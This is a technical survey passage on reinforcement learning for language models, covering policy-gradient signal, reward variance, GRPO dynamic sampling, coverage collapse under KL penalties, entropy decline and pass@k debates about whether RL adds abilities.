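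In a real German–English system, the right token ranked fourth or lower in about half of the contexts where the system's first choice was wrong, so the simulations predicted little improvement. Training raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, from 30.31 to 30.73. When Choshen and colleagues gave every translation the same reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72. They suspected that much of the gain came from making the system's most probable tokens even more probable, whatever the reward.

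A constant reward can have this effect even though its average update is zero. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% and every sample earns a reward of 1, sampling the more likely token widens the gap between their logits by 0.2 times the step size, while sampling the other narrows it by 1.8 times the step size. These changes cancel on average, but nine updates in ten make the policy more certain. Training visits each context only a few times, so in most contexts the offsetting update never happens.

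In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the test in two situations. When they fine-tuned a system on texts it had already learned from, the best method gained only about half a BLEU point. The gains were much larger when they fine-tuned a system on a new collection of texts.

| Training on the new collection | BLEU |
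|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with a constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with real rewards | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five translations per sentence | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on reference translations | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training compares several sampled translations of a sentence with one another. Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not maximise the expected reward, but it did best here among the methods that learned from rewards.

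The constant reward raised the probability of the system's most likely tokens more than the real rewards did but brought no improvement, so that increase cannot explain the gains on the new collection. The baseline probably helped because it made some rewards negative, so updates could also lower the probability of bad translations.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a system that has already learned from the reference translations of a text has little left to gain from rewards based on the same translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also agreed that pretraining was essential, and wrote that all their methods would fail from a random start because no sampled translation would earn a reward.

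### Why plain REINFORCE can be enough

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning a pretrained model requires PPO. They found that, after supervised training, a 7-billion-parameter model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely token and over 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, from the second token onwards. Choshen and colleagues had seen this concentration as an obstacle to exploration. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that it also makes large, erratic gradients unlikely, so using a critic to reduce noise further is not worth the bias it introduces.

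Their experiments with human-preference rewards supported this. Training reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the advantage estimate has no bias from bootstrapping, and it fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

They then compared complete methods. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

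| Method | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The largest gap may exaggerate PPO's weakness. On the dialogue task, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 and 61 for the two versions of REINFORCE, which suggests that this PPO run had gone wrong. The ranking still fits Wei and colleagues' later finding that a critic helps mainly with small batches, since Ahmadian and colleagues used large batches of 512 or 2,048 responses.

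A model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step still writes varied responses, whose rewards can be compared. If the top token had a probability of 60% at each of 50 steps, the response made up entirely of top tokens would appear about once in 120 billion attempts.

### Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward

Varied responses are no use to the policy gradient if they all score the same. To see why, take one prompt and subtract its expected reward $J$ from every reward, which leaves the average gradient unchanged:

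$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-J)\sum_{t=1}^{H} z_t\Big].$$

As before, $z_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, and $C$ is an upper limit on its average squared length. The average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. For $R-J$ this size is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses, and for the sum it is at most $\sqrt{CH}$. Hence

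$$\|\nabla J\| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{CH}.$$

Razin and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2023, $6H\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. They showed that PPO has the same limitation, because its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each batch. Neither bound depends on the expected reward, so a prompt whose responses all score 0.2 gives as little gradient as one whose responses all score 1, although the model still has a lot to learn about the first prompt.

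Optimisers such as Adam do not solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still dominate that gradient.

Supervised training provides a strong gradient even when the model rarely produces the correct response. Suppose that the correct response has a probability $p$ of 0.001 and its own logit, and that only this response earns a reward of 1. The exact policy gradient on that logit is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. Supervised training raises $\log p$, whose gradient on the same logit is $1-p$, or 0.999. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues proved that policy gradient takes time of order at least $1/\sigma^2$ to learn the correct response, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial model, while supervised training takes only order $\log(1/\sigma)$. With $p = 0.001$ and constants left out, that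 is about 1,000 against 3.5. But supervised training requires someone to supply the correct response.

Razin and colleagues measured how common such prompts are in seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the model's responses to many prompts earned low and nearly equal rewards. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the model was supposed to answer a question about a text but often just continued the text. PPO raised rewards less on these prompts than on others, and the more of them a dataset contained, the worse PPO did compared with supervised training.

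Poor sampling could also have caused this, so they built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They pretrained networks to spread their probability over several labels, which for some examples did not include the correct one. Even with exact gradients, the networks could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly.

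On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a reward of 0.12 on test prompts. Larger step sizes, more random sampling and an entropy bonus did not raise the training reward. An entropy bonus speeds up exact gradient ascent on a three-action bandit, but with a language model it spreads probability over a huge number of responses, nearly all useless. Supervised training before PPO raised the final test reward to 0.54.

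The supervised stage could be short. After supervised training on 1% of the prompts for 40% of the usual steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised stage. A few demonstrations were apparently enough to get the model to attempt the task, and then its responses differed in quality and PPO could improve them. These experiments did not include large models or rewards learned from human feedback.

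### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an accurate reward model can still produce a nearly flat objective, because accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy produces three responses with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, in order of increasing quality, and almost never produces gibberish. One reward model scores the responses 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and gibberish 0. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but nearly all of its score range separates the three responses from gibberish. A second model scores the responses 0.2, 0.1 and 1, and gibberish 0, so it ranks the first two in the wrong order. The gradient on the best response's logit is 0.00135 with the first model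 and 0.0765 with the second, about 57 times as large.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result covers language models in general but assumes exact gradients. They also proved that, for policies with a separate logit for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

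They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model represented true human preferences, and they trained five other reward models to imitate it using different mixtures of data. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but reduced the differences between scores, and put all the rewards on a common scale. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward variance at the start of training and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

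Training on the squeezed reward was slower than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on one reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But when training on a reward model, the true reward levelled off earlier and could then fall as the policy exploited the reward model's errors.

Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. In a comparison of four public reward models on several language models, the best reward model depended on the language model, so a ranking that ignores the policy may put the wrong one first. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

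### Groups with no successes

When an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, the scores for a prompt vary little if the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group, so if all 16 responses in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. At a success rate of 1%, this happens with probability $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%.

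| Success rate | Groups of 16 with identical rewards | Average number of responses until both a success and a failure appear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 10% | 19% | 10 |
| 1% | 85% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 |

The last column follows from the formula $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. The table is the same for success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, with successes and failures swapped.

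The average gradient comes entirely from the 15% of groups that contain a success, which makes the estimate noisier. Losing the signal from a group matters less at high success rates, because the model has little left to learn about the prompt, but such prompts still take up computation. As training makes more prompts easy, fewer groups in each batch contribute to the gradient.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. The algorithm generates 16 responses to each prompt, discards every group of responses that is entirely right or entirely wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until it has a batch of 512 mixed groups. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%.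 Before reinforcement learning, the model had scored close to zero, so reinforcement learning can do far more than the early translation experiments suggested.

Not all of the eight points come from better use of samples, because each update now requires generating more responses. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that published step counts leave out the discarded responses, and that the true number of sampling rounds can be about five times as high. *DAPO* had already argued that the longest responses often determine how long generation takes, so extra responses may add little time, and it reports reaching the same performance sooner.

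Critics have also claimed that dynamic sampling distorts what the model learns. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts this method amplifies the advantages of wrong responses more than those of correct ones. At a success rate of 1%, the average advantage becomes about seven times as large for a wrong response but hardly changes for a correct one.

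However, a discarded group would have contributed no gradient. Removing it changes the size of the average update but not its direction, apart from details of how the loss is averaged. The share of correct responses rises from 1% to 6.7% in the remaining groups, which offsets the imbalance that *Learning from Hard Prompts* describes, so the total push on correct and wrong responses grows equally. Medium-difficulty problems dominate GRPO's gradient with or without the filter.

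Learning more from hard prompts requires sampling more responses to them, which *Reinforce-Ada* does for prompts with low success rates. A method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops at the first correct response. If none appears, it replaces a failure with a correct response from earlier in training. This guarantees both correct and incorrect responses to compare, but reintroduces the problem of stale data.

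A filter that uses less compute drops the uniform groups without replacing them. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that this improved the performance they projected for very long runs. They also improved it by permanently removing any prompt that the model had learned to answer correctly at least 90% of the time, since an easy prompt usually stays easy.

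### How much a score can convey

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a pass-or-fail score can teach. If the success rate is $p$, the score carries on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. At 1%, a failure was almost certain in advance and tells the algorithm almost nothing (0.014 bits), while a rare success carries 6.6 bits. The length of the response makes no difference, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning may produce a hundredth of a bit.

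*DAPO* uses batches of 8,192 responses. The scores for one batch would carry at most 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte, if half the responses were correct, and about 83 bytes if 1% were.

A written demonstration carries much more information than a pass-or-fail score. If a model predicts a 1,000-token solution fairly well, with half a bit of surprisal per token, the solution carries 500 bits. Matching that with pass-or-fail scores would take about 6,200 responses at a 1% success rate. This comparison overstates the demonstration's advantage, though, because many of its bits concern wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

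A graded score can convey more than one bit. A reward model that reliably distinguished 16 equally common levels of quality would convey 4 bits per response. If nearly all its scores were the same, it would convey far less, however accurate its rankings were.

These limits apply to what the algorithm can learn about the task, not to how much the model's behaviour can change. A model that can both continue a text and answer questions about it needs very little information to switch from one to the other. Learning a skill it lacks should take much more, which may be why reinforcement learning works much better after pretraining.

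On-policy distillation provides feedback on every token. The model in training, called the student, writes a response. A stronger model, the teacher, then computes the probability it would have given to each token of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In its simplest form, the feedback on token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

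where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the KL penalty from human-feedback training with the teacher in place of the reference model.

Suppose a student model writes 1,000 tokens of algebra with one arithmetic mistake, a digit to which it gave a probability of 60% and the teacher model would have given 1%. The feedback on that digit is $\log(0.01/0.6)$, or about −4.1, while the feedback is close to zero wherever the two models give similar probabilities. Identifying the wrong token from only a score for the final answer would take many more responses. If the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary are available, the algorithm can also calculate the average feedback at each position exactly, instead of estimating it from one sampled token.

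Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation covers the situations the student reaches. Its main limitation is that it needs a teacher already better at the task, and it also pulls the student towards that teacher's errors. An automatic checker requires no teacher and can reward a solution that no existing model finds reliably. Scoring the individual steps of a solution is a compromise between on-policy distillation and automatic checking.

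### How performance grows with computation

Khatri and colleagues measured progress against GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. In experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, they found that the success rate $R$ on new maths problems followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the computation $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

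Here $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to achieve half of the total gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. With $B = 2$, training achieves 50% of the gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice that computation, and 94% at four times.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the earliest part, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the fit does not guarantee similar gains on other tasks.

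A method that leads early can end lower, so comparing methods requires looking at both their speed of progress and their performance ceiling. Larger batches and longer response limits both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. With the total batch size fixed, varying the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 barely changed the learning curve. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation.

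The ceiling also depended on numerical details. Calculating the logits with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch between the generation and training software, and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The base model and training problems stayed the same, so the lower ceiling came from the optimisation. In the final recipe, however, removing this or any other single improvement mostly affected the speed of learning and hardly changed the ceiling. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, $A$.

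Other researchers fit a straight line in the logarithm of the computation, so that each doubling adds the same amount. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this line with the S-curve and found that both fitted the observed part of training very well, because most runs end long before the curve flattens. Their forecasts differ beyond that part. For an S-curve with $B = 2$, a straight line with the same value and slope at the midpoint predicts 85% of the total gain one doubling later, close to the S-curve's 80%. After two doublings it predicts 119%, which is impossible if the ceiling is real.

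On maths problems, the extrapolations in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit. They were less reliable on coding and planning, where training was noisier. A developer who has seen only the middle of a run therefore cannot tell from the fit alone how close the ceiling is.

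## Loss of variety and the limits set by the base model

A run can also level off because fine-tuning has made the best responses rarer than they were in the base model. This can happen while the average reward is rising, so it can't be detected from the training curve. If the base model almost never writes a correct response, training that scores only final answers may need impractically many attempts to find one.

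### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a starting model by its response coverage, the average number of samples it needs to produce a best response. For a policy $\pi$ this is

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal Y^*_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ that earn the highest reward. Coverage is good when $\mathcal C_\pi$ is small. A model that succeeds half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another needs 2 and 100 samples, so $\mathcal C_\pi$ is 51. Hard prompts dominate the average.

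A base model with $\mathcal C=6$ on a single prompt writes a best response once in six attempts on average. Best-of-N sampling can use this without any training, by drawing several responses and returning the one with the highest reward. With 26 samples, at least one is a best response 99% of the time. Fine-tuning is meant to produce a best response in one attempt, and one might expect the amount of training needed to depend mainly on the base model's coverage.

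### How coverage collapses while reward rises

Huang and colleagues proved that the cost of REINFORCE can be far higher. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they constructed a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1, a separate logit for every response, and a base model with $\mathcal C\le 6$. They then ran exact gradient ascent with a step size $\alpha$ of at most 1/5. Before the policy can settle within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, its coverage must first deteriorate to

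$$\mathcal C_{\text{worst}}=e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)},$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The number of updates is at least of order $\mathcal C_{\text{worst}}/(\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon)$. If all the hidden constants were 1 and $\alpha$ were 0.2, reaching $\varepsilon=0.01$ would take about 1.1 million updates, and reaching $\varepsilon=0.0025$ would take 49 billion. Expected reward rises throughout the phase in which coverage collapses.

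A simplified example without a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of 0.9, and the base model writes A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 1/2. The remaining 1/3 is spread evenly over a million wrong responses with a reward of 0. B starts out three times as likely as A, so its logit rises faster, as in the earlier three-action problem.

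In that problem, the single bad action soon lost probability because its logit fell. Here a million wrong responses share the downward push, so each one's logit falls only slightly. The wrong responses therefore remain common relative to A for a long time, which prolongs the self-trapping that keeps B's logit rising.

With small steps, A's probability falls from 17% to about 0.24% before it recovers, while the expected reward rises from 0.62 to almost 0.9. If B's reward is 0.95 instead of 0.9, A's probability falls to about one in 58 million. At a step size of 0.2, recovery takes tens of thousands of updates in the first case and billions in the second. In both cases, sampling from the base model would have produced A in six attempts on average.

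### Why a KL penalty to the base model does not prevent it

Huang and colleagues' theorem holds for every strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty therefore does not guarantee protection for responses that the base model writes often.

The penalty $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ acts like a bonus for any response that has become rarer than in the base model. A response that is now $F$ times rarer gets a bonus of $\beta\log F$, which grows very slowly with $F$. On a prompt with $\mathcal C=6$, setting $\beta=0.005$ guarantees that the best penalised policy comes within 0.009 of the maximum reward. But with this $\beta$, the bonus reaches 0.1 only when the response has become 485 million times rarer.

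A stronger penalty takes effect sooner but also prevents most of the improvement. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, at $\beta=1$, this policy produces A only 22% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.77. A penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy therefore also allows the collapse.

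### Resetting the reference to the latest policy

Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong but regularly replacing the reference with the latest policy. Each round of training then looks for a modest improvement close to the current policy, and the improvements accumulate. If every round finds its exact optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

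Every round multiplies the probabilities of the best responses by the largest factor, so their combined probability can't fall. In the example at $\beta=1$, A's probability rises from 17% to 22% after one round, 48% after ten and 98% after fifty. After $t$ rounds, the gap to the best reward is at most $\beta\log\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/t$, a bound that depends only weakly on the base model's coverage.

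Real training finds each optimum only approximately, and errors can build up over many rounds. Huang and colleagues proved that the method still works if the KL divergence between each new policy and that round's exact optimum is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. The final gap is then at most $\beta\log(2\mathcal C_{\text{base}})/T$. On most prompts, every policy along the way also writes a best response at least half as often as the base model did. For $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}=6$ and 50 rounds, the permitted divergence is about 0.0000002, the gap is at most $0.05\beta$, and "most" means at least 77% of prompts.

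The theorem does not cover the work each round takes. Under the earlier assumptions of frozen features and a linear reward, a simplified PPO without clipping needs a number of gradient steps that grows as $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the features and rewards. This is polynomial, whereas a fixed reference can require exponentially many steps.

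In this analysis, clipping has a more limited role than the penalty. It limits how much a few large importance weights can distort the estimate from a batch, so training needs fewer samples, but it does not make the objective easier to optimise. The sample guarantee for clipped training with general policies assumes that each round's optimisation succeeds.

According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's training procedures already reset the reference policy periodically, and training for Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a squared-error objective with the latest policy as the reference. Huang and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee for a simplified version of the Kimi method, with a slightly worse growth rate of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$.

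Common practice is still far from the theory. Many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round, which is unlikely to meet the theory's strict tolerance, and some use no penalty at all. The theory treats a whole response as a single action and does not cover tasks in which the model interacts with an environment. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to occur in real training because their construction is so simple. They illustrate the benefit of resets with exact gradients on a small artificial problem, which does not show how often resets prevent a collapse in a language model.

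### The fall in entropy during reasoning training

Nobody can compute the total probability of all the best responses for a large model, but the entropy of its token choices is easy to monitor. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues monitored it while training eleven open models from four families with GRPO, REINFORCE and PRIME, without a KL penalty. In the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models achieved 76% of their eventual performance gain.

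They found that the score $R$ on test problems followed the entropy $H$ closely:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the runs. As entropy approaches zero, the predicted score approaches $b-a$, so a developer could estimate the final score early in a run. If entropy starts at 0.4 and ends at zero, the formula predicts that the first 73% of the fall brings 77% of the gain, close to the measured average.

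Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces tokens that the model already prefers. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the logits, the change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta\theta(a)\big).$$

Raising the logits of likely tokens lowers entropy, while raising those of unlikely tokens increases it. For example, a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 95% and 5% lowers the entropy to 0.20, and changing them to 85% and 15% raises it to 0.42. verl's *Recipe* (2025), Cui and colleagues' guide to running their method in the verl training software, reports that the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit stayed positive in their experiments, so entropy kept falling.

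*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful responses narrows the distribution, the narrower distribution produces fewer new kinds of success, and training then reinforces an even smaller set of responses. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that models whose entropy fell more severely were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

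*UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy to a smaller group of tokens, those that appear in correct responses and already have a very high probability under the model. When training excluded these tokens, entropy rose in all three models tested. This is good evidence that they contribute to the fall, but the test does not show that higher entropy improves the final model.

PPO's clipping also affects entropy. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while one at 80% reaches it at 96%. The upper limit therefore restricts unlikely tokens much more in absolute terms. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The effect appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on random rewards and in a 3-billion-parameter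 model trained on real ones.

### Remedies for the loss of entropy

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews work reporting that sampling at a higher temperature during training delays the fall in entropy but does not stop it. Another remedy, Clip-higher, raises only PPO's upper clip limit so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability.

Cui and colleagues' two methods act only on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics, with averages over seven benchmarks.

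| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

The gains are larger for the bigger model and for the harder AIME problems. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The guide's claim of improvement on every benchmark is overstated, since Clip-Cov scored below GRPO at both model sizes on AMC, another mathematics competition. The published averages also differ slightly from the plain means of the seven scores, and by those means Clip-Cov would be the better method at 7 billion parameters.

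*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a later comparison, makes entropy look less useful as a target. It tested several remedies on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no ranking that held across sizes and measures. Clip-Cov had the best average at the smaller size and KL-Cov at the larger. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models scored 61% and 71% on MATH-500. Low entropy does not always mean a poor policy, since a policy that always writes the same correct proof also has zero entropy.

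In the same comparison, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every response then failed, the responses to most prompts all received the same reward, which gave the model nothing to learn from, and few tokens met the condition for Clip-Cov to act. Its score stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

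### Success in one attempt and in many

If fine-tuning makes some correct responses rarer, a model may solve more problems on its first attempt than it did before fine-tuning, but fewer when it has hundreds of attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 over the two problems has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

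*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in nearly every comparison. Its mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all trained with GRPO. The trained models did better at small $k$, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$.

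The same trend appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images. The programming result matters because a model can reach the right number in mathematics through faulty reasoning, but it is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check for lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one response contained valid reasoning. On the much harder AIME 2024, the same was true of five out of six problems, excluding one unclear case. The base models' many-sample scores therefore reflect some real ability, though the checks covered few problems.

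In their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. On test problems from the same collection, the trained models' pass@1 remained 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. A better algorithm could in principle turn much of the base model's success over 256 samples into first-attempt success.

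Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's, its many-sample scores improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small penalty during training for KL divergence from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This fits Huang and colleagues' result that such a penalty does not protect coverage, but the mechanism may be different, such as interference between prompts.

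### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue and colleagues concluded from these results that current reinforcement learning finds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and only makes existing ones more likely. On AIME 2024, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's responses, though the researchers checked this on only two problems, with 16 responses each.

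By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts plotted. The base model's size therefore did not prevent it from learning to solve more problems. The distilled model was trained on complete solutions from a stronger model, whereas the models trained with reinforcement learning had to find their own.

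*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) cites a study which found that sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, with no further training, could match or outperform reinforcement learning. By contrast, another study it cites argued that training on checked answers does improve the reasoning itself.

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer and reportedly expands what a model can solve. Huang and colleagues report that ProRL also resets its reference model periodically, because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the updates. Yue and colleagues did not test longer training with resets, and they explicitly left open whether longer training could eventually take a model past its base. The two positions are compatible if ordinary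 runs narrow coverage and longer runs with resets widen it, but a fair test would have to vary training length and resets separately.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim about curriculum training. A curriculum could help because skills learned on easy problems carry over to hard ones. For example, if a problem requires two steps and a model performs each correctly 1% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on the separate steps raises each success rate to 90%, the model solves the problem 81% of the time, without ever having been rewarded for solving it. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the model could already perform each step occasionally.

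Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem. A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so a base model would solve everything with enough attempts. At $k=256$, a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts appears solvable in only 23% of tests. Raising the success rate per attempt to 50% would make the problem practical to solve, and many users would call this a new ability even though the base model could already do it occasionally. Users would also need a way to check answers to benefit from one correct response among 256.

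### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu calculated how much training is needed depending on the base model's chance of success. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of $k$. They also assume that the model computes its logits linearly from fixed features, and that some setting of its weights gives the correct next token a higher logit than every other token, by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The only feedback is whether the whole response is correct.

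Where the base model succeeds with probability at least $\alpha$, their method reaches an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

scored responses, apart from constants and logarithms. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 20,000. They also proved that no method can do much better on every problem of this kind.

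The method first samples one response from the policy in training. If that fails, it samples more from a mixture of the base model and random tokens until one succeeds or it reaches a fixed limit. It then makes any successful response more likely. Because the extra responses come partly from the base model, training can't lose access to the base model's good responses, as it can in Huang and colleagues' setting, where the policy generates all its own data. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave out importance weights, so the updates do not follow the exact policy gradient.

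When the base model does no better on a prompt than choosing tokens at random, its chance of success is $k^{-N}$, where $k$ is the number of possible tokens and $N$ is the number of tokens in the response. Training may then need about $k^N$ scored responses. With 32 possible tokens and a response of 128 tokens, this is about $5\times10^{192}$.

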